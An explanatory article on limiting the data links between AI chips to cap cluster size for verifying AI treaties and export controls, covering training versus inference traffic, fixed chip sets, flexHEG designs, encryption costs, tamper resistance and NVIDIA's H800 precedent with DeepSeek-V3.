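# Limiting AI cluster size by controlling the links between chips

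## Why would a treaty limit the links between AI chips?

A link limit, or interconnect limit, restricts the data that AI chips may exchange. Researchers have proposed it as a way to verify an international agreement on AI. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips at once, and those chips have to exchange huge amounts of data during training. A finished model can answer its users from far fewer chips, and the questions and answers contain very little data. So a government might show a rival that it is not training a large new model by showing that hardly any data can pass between its groups of chips. It would not have to reveal its models, code or data.

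The proposal comes in two forms. One lets each chip exchange data at full speed only with a fixed set of partners. The other sets a bandwidth cap, or maximum data rate, between one group of chips and the rest. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea to 2024 work by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, and reports a trial on four chips that is one of the first on real hardware.

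### The wiring of a cluster

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is an example of how a cluster is built. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, four GPUs and two ordinary processors share a tray, which is roughly equivalent to an older server. A rack holds 18 trays, for a total of 72 GPUs. Switches connect every GPU in the rack to every other over a short-range network called NVLink, at 1,800 gigabytes a second per GPU.

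A cluster consists of many such racks. Data travel between racks over a different network, Ethernet or InfiniBand (a rival standard for fast computer networks), through adapters that NVIDIA rates at 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second per GPU. The NVLink figure is eighteen times that, but it counts both directions and the adapter figure counts only one. In each direction, NVLink is therefore about nine times as fast.

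The successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps the 72 GPUs per rack. NVIDIA lists 3,000 gigabytes a second per GPU inside the rack and 450 outside it, both directions summed in each case, so the ratio has slipped to just under seven. (The inner figure is lower than the 3,600 in Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.)

In the previous design the fast zone was a single server, typically of eight GPUs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a link speed of 900 gigabytes a second per GPU for the H100 generation. It also says that splitting each layer of a model over eight chips is 10 to 30 times slower in servers whose GPUs communicate only over the general-purpose PCIe bus, at 32 to 64 gigabytes a second.

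Communication in a cluster is already very fast among a few chips and slower among many. A link limit deliberately widens that gap by restricting the network between small groups of chips while leaving the network within each group alone.

### Training, inference and four ways to divide a model

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu et al., 2026) breaks a training step into four parts. In the forward pass, the tokens go through the layers and the model predicts the next token at every position. The backward pass then calculates, for each parameter, how the prediction error would change if that parameter changed; the full set of these values is the gradient. Next, the chips add up the gradients over a batch, usually one to ten million tokens. Finally,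 the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Inference means running the finished model. It needs only the forward pass: no gradients, no change to the parameters.

A single chip is too slow and has too little memory for a large training run. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that one GPU would take more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. A model of 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training needs four to ten times that for gradients, activations and other working data, but a Rubin GPU has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore have to divide the work among many chips, which they do in four main ways.

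*Data parallelism* trains several full copies of the model on different text. Each copy runs its forward and backward passes independently, and then all the copies average their gradients so that they make the same update and stay identical. The gradient has one number for every parameter, so the data each copy has to share is as large as the model. A common averaging method arranges *p* participants in a ring, and each one sends 2(*p* − 1)/*p* times the size of the gradient, which is nearly twice its size when *p* is large.

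*Pipeline parallelism* places successive layers on different machines. Each machine passes its activations (the intermediate results) to the next, and during training gradients pass back the other way. *Tensor parallelism* splits the arithmetic inside every layer across chips, which must then merge their partial results several times per layer. *Expert parallelism* applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many sub-networks called "experts". Each token uses only a few experts, which sit on different chips, so its data must travel to those chips and back. NVIDIA cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, as a case where every chip in a rack needs to exchange data with all the others.

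The numbers in the following table come from an example by Avesani and colleagues for a model the size of GPT-2 (about 128 million parameters) on eight chips. The model is tiny by current standards, but the proportions are instructive. A mini-batch is the portion of text the chips process at one time.

| Method | What crosses the links | How often | Usual place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole gradient, about 256 MB | Once per parameter update | Between servers or racks |
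| Pipeline | Activations, about 50 MB forward, and as much gradient data back | Once per mini-batch at each boundary | Between servers or racks |
| Tensor | Activations, about 50 MB, merged across all eight chips | Four times per layer, every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds | Inside the fast zone |
| Expert | Each token's activations, to its experts and back | Two exchanges per expert layer | Inside the fast zone, with some spill-over |

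How much expert traffic spills over from NVLink to InfiniBand depends on how widely the experts are spread across chips. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that expert traffic is no greater than tensor traffic when the experts are on few chips. It also finds that spreading them widely adds little traffic but moves some of it to InfiniBand. Large training runs usually combine several kinds of parallelism, as *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) notes. Tensor parallelism needs the fast links, so gradients and pipeline activations go over the slower network.

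### The gap between training and inference traffic

A big model needs several chips just to hold it, and those chips exchange data constantly during inference. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) describes inference as largely reusing the communication patterns of the forward pass. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) finds the same ranking as in training, with the most traffic from tensor parallelism and the least from pipelines. This traffic stays within one copy of the model. Copies that serve different users don't need to exchange anything, because they have no gradients to average. If one copy fits inside a group of chips, the only data that must cross the group's boundary in normal service are the users' tokens going in and the model's tokens coming out.

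Sarbakysh and Moskvin put numbers on this with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the gradient comes to 1.342 × 10¹² bytes, about 1.3 terabytes. Each group of chips must send that much and receive that much at every step. They take ten seconds as a reasonable length for a step, which gives

2 × 1.3 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes per second,

and they round this to 10¹¹. For inference they take a group of 72 GPUs, each handling about 10,000 tokens a second (a generous figure for existing hardware), at two bytes per token:

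72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second,

or roughly 10⁶. Training needs about a hundred thousand times more. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves call them imprecise: a step could easily take several times longer or shorter, and throughput varies with the hardware. Their small trial also showed a gap of about this size.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) provides a useful check, with an older calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on groups of 128 H100 chips. It gives 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for training and 85 kilobytes a second for inference, a ratio of 1.5 million. The two estimates are not fully independent, since Scher supervised the 2026 project. Per direction, the training figures are almost identical, although the older calculation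 uses a smaller model and a shorter step. The inference figures differ by a factor of 17, mostly because the older estimate assumes about 300 tokens a second per chip and the newer one 10,000. The faster a group of chips can serve text, the more data it legitimately needs to move, and the smaller the gap between inference and training.

A limit on the links could still slow training a great deal. At 10⁶ bytes a second, sending the gradient of the 671-billion-parameter model once would take about 15 days, while an ordinary training run sends one every ten seconds.

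By the same arithmetic, a modest cut in network speed would achieve little. The adapters of a GB300 rack can together move about 7 × 10¹² bytes a second in each direction, about fifty times the average the training example requires. Operators buy the extra capacity because gradients travel in bursts, as Avesani and colleagues explain, and expensive chips may sit idle until a burst is over. A limit that cut the outer network's speed tenfold would make the bursts longer and the run somewhat slower. To make training impractical, the limit has to be much closer to what inference needs.

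The size of the gap between training and inference traffic depends on how a model is trained. Gradients are the largest data that groups of chips can exchange, so a developer under a limit would look for something smaller to send. One option is to pass activations down a pipeline. In Llama 3.1, a token takes 17 bits, while its activations between two layers are 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that pipeline traffic is at least 1,000 times plain token traffic, which is still a large difference but far less than 1.5 million. Developers can also reduce traffic by having copies of a model average their gradients less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin caution that the gap applies mainly to pre-training in which every parameter changes. Reinforcement learning, where a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the scores, is mostly inference with a little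 conventional training.

### What the limit would stand in for

Scher and Thiergart consider a treaty whose goal is to verify that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, meaning one whose total computation exceeds an agreed threshold. A link limit does nothing about undeclared data centres, which have to be found through inspections and supply-chain tracking. Its advantage for known chips is that they can go on serving users. Switching them all off would be easier to verify, but few governments would agree to it.

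The other reason to limit links is that a state can show it is complying while revealing little sensitive information. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a tradeoff in which whatever a state discloses to prove its compliance may also make it less secure. In AI the sensitive material is models, data and code, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider only schemes that protect it from theft. Some alternatives to a link limit could expose this material. A network tap, for example, copies the data passing between chips so that someone can analyse it. Checking a link limit requires only the amount and rate of the traffic, so the traffic itself can stay encrypted. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that traffic volumes alone might reveal something about the models in use, though they expect this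 to be easy to manage. Because the method measures so little, it cannot show, for instance, which of two models a group of chips is serving.

A limit on links is not the same thing as a limit on training computation, though proposals sometimes slide from one to the other. Total computation is a product:

number of chips × operations per second that each chip achieves × time.

A link limit acts only on the first factor, by restricting how many chips can work efficiently on one model. It is a usable proxy because the other two factors are hard to increase enough to compensate. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, the full Llama 3.1 run takes about 70 days on some 16,000 chips. At the same rate per chip, one isolated group of 128 chips would need more than 23 years.

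Still, a limit on the number of linked chips only loosely limits the amount of training. A developer could train for longer, though Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not regard this as a major concern because a reasonable limit would make a run roughly 100 times slower. Chips also improve, so a fixed limit on group size would allow more training with each generation unless it was revised. NVIDIA projects that a Vera Rubin system will train a large mixture-of-experts model in a month with a quarter of the GPUs that its GB200 racks would need. Several groups of chips might also train a model together over whatever slow connection remains between them. Computation is itself only a proxy for danger. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a cap on training operations, does not establish whether the rule addresses the risk that motivated it.

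A treaty could instead count computation directly, and Scher and Thiergart discuss how that would work. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done. The other side would re-run a sample of the declared jobs in a facility that both sides trusted, until the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a violation. This would measure something much closer to what the treaty is meant to limit. But it requires a mutually trusted data centre and a way to re-run secret code without leaking it, and neither is ready, whereas an inspector can look at cables and switches in person.

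### Prover and verifier

In the verification literature, the *prover* is the party that must show its compliance, and the *verifier* is the party that checks it. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's set-up, the prover is a company that owns the chips and the verifier is an auditor. The auditor proposes the limit and supplies monitoring software, and the company installs the software and hands over the readings. Harack and colleagues use the same terms for states, each of which may be both prover and verifier, proving its own compliance while checking its rival's.

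How secure the limit must be depends on whether the prover, the party whose compliance is being checked, is a company or a rival state. Scher and Thiergart consider a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, in which the most capable state agencies would carry out any evasion. Baker and colleagues also want methods that work against a state determined to hide what it is doing. Such a prover owns the building and controls who works there, so it can open the racks, add a cable, or alter the software that counts the bytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their own software monitor as "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the prover's machines. It might be enough for a company that wants to reassure its regulator, but between rival states the limit has to be in hardware that the prover cannot secretly change. Scher and Thiergart suggest special network switches monitored by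 cameras and visiting inspectors, though they acknowledge that a government that decided to leave the treaty could easily replace them. The fixed set goes further and builds the restriction in when the chips are made.

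## How can a chip be made to talk only to approved chips?

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described the fixed set in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024). They were writing about export controls rather than treaties. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, and they were looking for technical features that would let manufacturers sell some of those chips abroad. A fast chip in a foreign data centre is less worrying if its owner can't connect it to thousands of others to train a large model. Three months before the paper, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had published new chip rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), with a request for comments. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also lists selling chips in fixed sets as a way to enforce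 export conditions.

Someone other than the owner decides in advance which chips belong to a fixed set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such a set, called a pod, in which each chip has permission to connect only to the other chips in the pod. They exchange data at full speed, and the pod keeps a slow connection to the outside for loading programs and serving users. These limits don't restrict what the chips compute, so the owner can run any model that fits in the pod and can still train small ones.

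*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty hardware mechanisms, mentions a limit of 1 gigabyte a second on communication outside the pod, an idea that goes back to a Commerce Department request for comment. The limit has to cover the pod as a whole, or be far lower for each chip. If each of 72 chips could send 1 gigabyte a second, together they could send the gradient of the 671-billion-parameter model discussed above in about 19 seconds, which would hardly hinder training.

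### The lock, step by step

The lock depends on public-key cryptography. Each chip holds a private key, a long secret number, and anyone may know the public key that belongs to it. The chip signs messages with its private key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but producing one requires the private key. O'Gara and colleagues, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, name most of the parts of a lock built on such keys. In order, they could work like this:

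1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and records the public key.
2. An authority, which could be the manufacturer, a regulator or a group of governments, signs a list of the public keys that belong to one set. Every chip holds the authority's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite. If the owner adds a chip to the list, the signature no longer matches.
3. At start-up, each chip checks that its firmware (its built-in control software) carries a valid signature. It then sends each neighbour a new random number. The neighbour signs the number and returns it, and the first chip checks the answer against the public keys on its list. The neighbour runs the same test in the other direction. A recording of an old answer is useless, because the number is different every time.
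4. The two chips agree on a session key, a temporary shared secret, and use it to encrypt the data they exchange. Encryption with a shared secret is much faster than public-key cryptography.
5. If a device fails the test, the connection stays closed or runs only at the low outside rate.

The lock needs encryption, even though its purpose isn't secrecy, because an owner could otherwise let two genuine chips identify each other and then splice a third device into the cable. O'Gara and colleagues also want the chips to check for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and to stop working if they find any.

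The lock also has to cover every route out of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner could send data over the PCIe bus to the server's ordinary processor and from there to chips in other sets. At 32 to 64 gigabytes a second per chip, 72 chips with unrestricted PCIe connections could move at least 2,300 gigabytes a second. The training example above needs only about 130 gigabytes a second in each direction. O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a delay to PCIe connections as a deterrent. A delay alone would probably achieve little, because gradients are sent in bulk and a delay at the start adds little to the time a long transfer takes. A cap on the data rate would be more effective.

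### Why the permitted sets must be closed

Suppose that the authority gives each chip a list of permitted partners and allows at most two names on a list. Four chips could then form a chain:

A – B – C – D

Chip A is not allowed to exchange data with chip D directly, but B can pass A's data to C, and C can pass it to D, so the four chips work as one cluster. The chain could grow to four thousand chips without any chip having more than two partners. This is a practical problem because the ring method of averaging gradients, described above, needs exactly two neighbours per participant, so a limit of two partners per chip would permit a ring of any length.

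The solution is to give every member of a set the same list:

| Chip | Partners in a chain | Partners in closed sets |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | A, C | A |
| C | B, D | D |
| D | C | C |

In the right-hand column, A and B form one set and C and D another, and no fast connection joins them. The general condition is easy to write down. Let *P*(*x*) be the chips on *x*'s list, including *x* itself. The sets are closed if

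*P*(*y*) = *P*(*x*) for every chip *y* in *P*(*x*).

Two lists are then either identical or have no chip in common. If each list is limited to *N* names, no cluster can have more than *N* chips. Each chip must also accept only one list at a time. Otherwise, B could hold one valid list with A and another with C, and the three would again form a chain.

The "adjustable cap" that O'Gara and colleagues discuss as an alternative to the fixed set runs into this problem. Chips check one another's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and a regulator can raise or lower the permitted number of connections. O'Gara and colleagues first describe the cap as a limit on the total number of interconnected chips, or on the bandwidth between them, but their technical details describe a limit on how many chips each chip may communicate with. Only a limit on the total restricts the size of a cluster,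 and a chip can't calculate that total by counting its neighbours. They note that network adapters and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. A shared, signed list solves this by giving each chip the whole membership, so the chip doesn't have to detect every other chip on the network.

Both designs belong to what O'Gara and colleagues call verifiable cluster configuration, which also covers mechanisms that only report how chips are connected. A developer that has to declare its training computation might leave out half of its chips. If each chip produced a signed record of the chips it was connected to, an auditor could notice the omission, even if the rules set no limit on cluster size. Reporting and limiting would use the same chip identities and signatures, so a government could start with reporting and add a limit later.

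### FlexHEG's maximum cluster size

Petrie and colleagues make Kulp's fixed set part of a larger design called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would go through the secure processor, which could encrypt, block or slow it. Governments could agree on many rules for this processor to apply, such as a limit on the total computation in a training run. The simplest rule is a maximum cluster size, which they base on the fixed set.

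By default, a flexHEG chip would exchange data with other chips only at a very low rate. An owner who wanted a small cluster would list the chips in it. The chips' secure processors would check with one another that they all had the same list (the closed-set condition) and that the chips' combined computing speed was below a threshold. They would open the fast connections only if both checks passed.

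The threshold applies to operations per second, so it would not become looser with each new generation of chips, as a limit on the number of chips would. Petrie and colleagues give an H100's speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. A threshold of 10¹⁷, chosen here for illustration, would allow a cluster of 50 H100s, or of 25 chips that were twice as fast. Better algorithms could still let developers do more with the same computation, so Petrie and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold.

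They also consider several exceptions to the low outside rate. The limit could be an average over several days, so that an owner could load a model quickly at the start of a job. This wouldn't help a training run that exchanges gradients every ten seconds, though it might help one whose copies of the model synchronise rarely. Fast backups could be allowed if only the same cluster could decrypt them. A regulator could also sign a particular workload, such as inference on a model known to be safe, and the secure processor would lift the limits while the chip ran it.

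In flexHEG, the owner chooses the members of a cluster after buying the chips, which is much more convenient than the original fixed set, where membership is already decided. But if owners could freely dissolve and rebuild clusters, a chip might carry the results of one cluster's training into another, so the rules for re-pairing matter as much as the size limit.

Petrie and colleagues also see the size limit as a safeguard for owners. Small clusters would be exempt from all other rules. Chips would need regular firmware updates to keep working, and a future authority might use those updates to impose ever harsher restrictions. To guard against this, an owner could always go back to a permanently approved version containing only a basic rule, such as the size limit.

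### The cost of encrypting the links

Encryption can enforce the membership list by itself. If only listed chips have the keys, an unlisted chip that receives the data can't use it. The difficulty is the amount of data. Petrie and colleagues estimate the cost for an H100, whose NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes a second. *ML Engineering* breaks this figure down into 450 in each direction. The total is the right number to use here, because a chip has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives. Petrie and colleagues assume about 60 operations per byte for AES-256, a standard cipher:

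900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 60 operations per byte = 5.4 × 10¹³ operations per second

5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.7%

They round this to 3% of the chip's operations and call it an order-of-magnitude estimate. It may be less accurate than that. Their source for the 60 operations is "Claude and wikipedia" (Claude is an AI chatbot). Also, the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations are mostly multiplications and additions in circuits built for matrix arithmetic, while AES mostly substitutes and rearranges bytes, which those circuits can't do. A real design would need dedicated encryption circuits, which would take up chip area and use power rather than reduce the arithmetic the chip can do.

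The estimate also leaves out authentication, the extra step that lets the receiver detect altered data. A lock that has to hold against the chips' owner needs this step, because the owner may know exactly what one chip is sending to another. With some common encryption methods, the owner could then replace the message in transit without knowing the key, and so send outside data into a set at full speed.

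Links have also become faster since 2024. Tom's Hardware lists a Rubin GPU's NVLink connections at 3,600 gigabytes a second. At that speed, the same method requires about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, four times the H100 figure. The share would stay at about 3% only if the rest of the chip had also become about four times faster.

If full encryption took too much computing power, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the secure processors could instead send one another authentication challenges at random moments. This would take hardly any computing power, but both they and O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that it would be less secure. A challenge shows that a genuine chip is present at that moment, but not that the data sent between challenges come from that chip. An owner might therefore leave a listed chip connected to answer the challenges while an unlisted one did the work.

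### What existing chips can already do

Several parts of the lock are already on the market. As Ansari describes, the H100 has keys that the manufacturer fused into it, and it checks the signatures on its firmware when it starts. It can also produce a signed report on its state, which a protected part of the server's ordinary processor verifies. These features provide device authentication, which covers much of the first and third steps above. The H100 also has dedicated circuits for AES-GCM, a form of AES that includes authentication, but O'Gara and colleagues note that it uses them for PCIe traffic, not NVLink traffic.

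These features belong to confidential computing, a technology that lets customers process secret data on machines they don't control. Cloud customers wanted it for their own purposes, so some of the hardware needed for a fixed set may be built even without a treaty. O'Gara and colleagues expected that protecting work spread over several GPUs would also require encryption on the NVLink ports. NVIDIA has advertised protection of NVLink traffic for Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Ansari still describes confidential computing as limited to single GPUs, but relies on 2024 work that predates NVIDIA's claim.

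Operators can already divide a cluster into isolated groups. *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement* (2026) describes how vSphere, a program for managing virtual machines, detects which GPUs share NVLink connections and offers them to administrators in groups, such as a partition of four. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric* describes cloud services that keep customers' GPUs apart on a shared network and reassign them on request. Such a partition looks much like a fixed set from the outside, but the operator can change it at any time. O'Gara and colleagues think management software might be the easiest solution for a cooperative owner, but doubt that it could securely enforce a limit on anyone else.

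The main missing piece is a lock that the owner can't open. No existing chip compares a signed membership list with its neighbours' lists and slows its other connections if they differ. Ansari confirms that no such restriction exists yet, and rates chip-level networking limits as "speculative", the lowest of four grades of feasibility. Limits imposed by equipment outside the chip, such as switches, rate higher. The grade seems too low for the individual parts, but it is reasonable for the complete lock, which also has to withstand an owner who keeps the chip in a private building for years.

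Petrie and colleagues expect the research for flexHEG to take several years. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a related mechanism that counts a chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough of the chips in use.

### Secret keys and tamper resistance

The lock works only if private keys stay secret. An owner who extracts the key from one listed chip can make another device pass as that chip. The authority's signing key is far more valuable, since anyone who steals it can approve a set of any size. Petrie and colleagues would therefore require signatures from several parties, such as five of seven governments, so that one stolen key wouldn't be enough and no single government could change the rules.

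O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner may be able to get around a cluster limit by compromising a few chips and using them as a bridge for averaged gradients. Falsifying a count of all the computation in a training run would instead require tampering with practically every chip. In the training example, a group of 72 chips has to send and receive about 130 gigabytes a second. One GPU's network adapter in a GB300 rack carries 100 gigabytes a second in each direction, so two compromised chips could handle the average traffic, although bursts would call for a few more. The other chips could be genuine and exchange data only with chips on their list.

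The chips themselves therefore need strong physical protection. Petrie and colleagues propose enclosures with a fine mesh of conductors in the walls. Drilling or cutting into the walls changes the mesh's electrical properties, and the enclosure's electronics then erase the secret keys and permanently disable the AI chip. IBM and another company already sell small security processors in enclosures with the highest US government rating for physical protection. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off much more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that an H100-sized chip producing 700 watts would run at about 62 °C behind two centimetres of solid copper whose outer surface was kept at 20 °C, so cooling doesn't rule the idea out. They don't know whether a state could break into the best existing enclosures, or how much that would cost per chip.

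The design has other weak points. If the secure processor is separate from the AI chip, someone in the supply chain could take the AI chip before the two are joined and use it without restrictions, unless the manufacturer makes the AI chip unable to run without its own secure processor. If the enclosure destroys the chip when an alarm goes off, a false alarm would destroy the owner's expensive hardware, and a rival that found a way to set off many alarms at once could disable a whole data centre.

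The record of trusted hardware is another reason for caution. Ansari gives the example of SGX, a protected area in some Intel processors, in which researchers have repeatedly found serious weaknesses. Some attacks inferred secrets from side effects such as timing, and others deliberately caused errors. These failures show that a design can look secure for years before someone finds the flaw, though they don't prove that a simpler lock would fail too.

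People who work on these designs disagree about how much protection is enough. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) calls it essential that nobody can feasibly bypass the check without destroying the device, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari considers this the wrong standard and thinks it is enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use. Petrie and colleagues accept the weaker standard where inspectors have access to the chips and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately.

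For a treaty on large training runs, the weaker standard has a good deal to be said for it. Such runs take weeks or months, so inspectors have time to find broken seals. If the bridge attack requires two compromised chips in every 72, a random check of 100 chips has about a 94% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − (70/72)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94

This assumes that tampering always leaves a visible trace and that the owner is cheating with all of its chips. If it cheated with only a tenth of its groups of chips, inspectors would need to check about a thousand chips to have the same chance of catching it. They would also need the right to open racks that are in use, and someone would have to replace any chips they damaged.

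## What did earlier speed limits on chips achieve?

The fixed set is still only a proposal, but NVIDIA has twice sold chips it deliberately slowed down. In 2021 it limited how fast its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. In 2022 it began making data-centre GPUs with slower links so that it could keep selling to China under a new US export rule. The Chinese company DeepSeek went on to train one of the best models of 2024 on these GPUs. It is mostly wrong to infer from this that bandwidth limits don't work, though people often do. The mining limiter gets less attention, but it is probably the more worrying precedent for a link limit.

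### The US bandwidth threshold

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse most applications. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions and every connection except those to working memory.
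- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to at least 4,800.

NVIDIA's A100, then a standard chip for training, narrowly met both thresholds, and the newer H100 easily exceeded them. A chip that fell below either threshold needed no licence, and slowing a chip's links reduced its usefulness less than slowing its arithmetic. NVIDIA therefore left the AI arithmetic speed unchanged and cut the NVLink speed to 400 gigabytes a second, creating the A800 from the A100 and the H800 from the H100.

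| Chip | NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | Bits × trillions of operations per second | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | No | Yes |

The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher speed, so NVIDIA could not have complied just by lowering the speed with a driver setting that customers could change back. NVIDIA said at the time that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. However, the bureau relied on the highest figure in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure to establish a chip's speed.

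The rule also had a lower tier for chips that reached either 150 gigabytes a second or 8 trillion operations a second, according to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*. This tier carried only anti-terrorism controls, which apply to countries such as Iran and North Korea, so it didn't stop sales of the H800 to China.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the bandwidth condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release, attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security, without going into detail. In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security adds that certain chips below the old line could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. (One of its replies to commenters says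 that it is keeping the bandwidth parameter. The new thresholds don't contain one, so the reply looks like a drafting error.)

Under the new rule, a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 needs a licence whatever the speed of its links. A chip that scores only 1,600 needs one too if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The bureau added the density test so that buyers couldn't get around the rule by combining many smaller chips.

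The old bandwidth condition had excluded some gaming cards that are very fast at arithmetic but have no fast links to other chips. After dropping that condition, the bureau had to write a separate exemption for consumer chips. For a few high-end gaming models, it still required exporters to notify it before shipping them to China.

The bureau remained open to hardware limits. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, notes that the 2023 rule invited proposals for hardware that would limit the training of large models and suggested that chips with such hardware could be exempt. CNAS describes one mechanism that, like the fixed set, would limit cluster size. The 2022 threshold did not limit cluster size, so a buyer could connect as many H800s as it could get.

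### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the model DeepSeek developed into R1, the example in the traffic calculations above. It uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek (2024) trained it on 2,048 H800s, in servers of eight, and reports using 2.788 million chip-hours. Almost all of this, 2.664 million chip-hours, went into pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took just under two months. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million is the total chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, and leaves out earlier research and test runs.

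Inside a server, each H800 could send 200 gigabytes a second over NVLink, or about 160 in practice. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that each server had eight InfiniBand adapters to make up for the slower NVLink. The export rule did not prevent these additions, which gave every GPU another 50 gigabytes a second to other servers.

DeepSeek's engineers then designed both the model and the training program around the hardware:

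- They avoided tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links, and saved enough memory elsewhere to manage without it. They divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers.
- Each token uses eight of the 256 specialised experts in a layer, and these could be in eight different servers. The engineers restricted every token to four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right GPUs.
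- They sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved the data compared with the usual 16 bits. The results came back at 16 bits because accuracy suffered otherwise.
- They wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a GPU compute on one portion of the text while it exchanges data for another.

DualPipe, which overlaps communication with computation, mattered most. DeepSeek estimates that communication between servers would have taken about as long as the computation, so without overlap the GPUs would have spent roughly half their time waiting. With DualPipe, nearly all of the communication happened while the GPUs were computing.

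Communication in the background still used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks, about 15%, during training. Zhao and colleagues also tried a more compact number format for the data. It kept the model accurate, but encoding and decoding could add 50% to 100% overhead to communication, so they left it out.

It is hard to say how much the slower NVLink cost DeepSeek, because nobody trained the same model on H100s. A rough comparison is possible with Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on H100s at full speed. Zhao and colleagues put the computation at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. For V3's pre-training, the average speed per chip was

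250 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Llama's training on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 16,000 chips for 70 days, also works out at about 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. The match is partly luck, because DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed, while Meta used 16-bit numbers and had to coordinate eight times as many chips. These differences mean the comparison can't isolate the effect of the links, but a very large slowdown would be hard to miss.

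The number of chips may have been a tighter limit. DeepSeek's type of network could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

### Does V3 show that bandwidth limits fail?

DeepSeek's V3 shows that this limit was too weak to prevent large training runs. The bureau had reached much the same view of the slower chips more than a year before DeepSeek published its results. A treaty limit would differ from the export rule in size and location.

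NVIDIA cut the H800's NVLink speed by a factor of 2.25. Limiting a group of 72 of DeepSeek's GPUs to the 1 gigabyte a second mentioned earlier would be a cut by a factor of 3,600, because their adapters could together send 3,600 gigabytes a second to the rest of the cluster. A cap close to what inference needs would be stricter still, cutting that speed by a factor in the millions.

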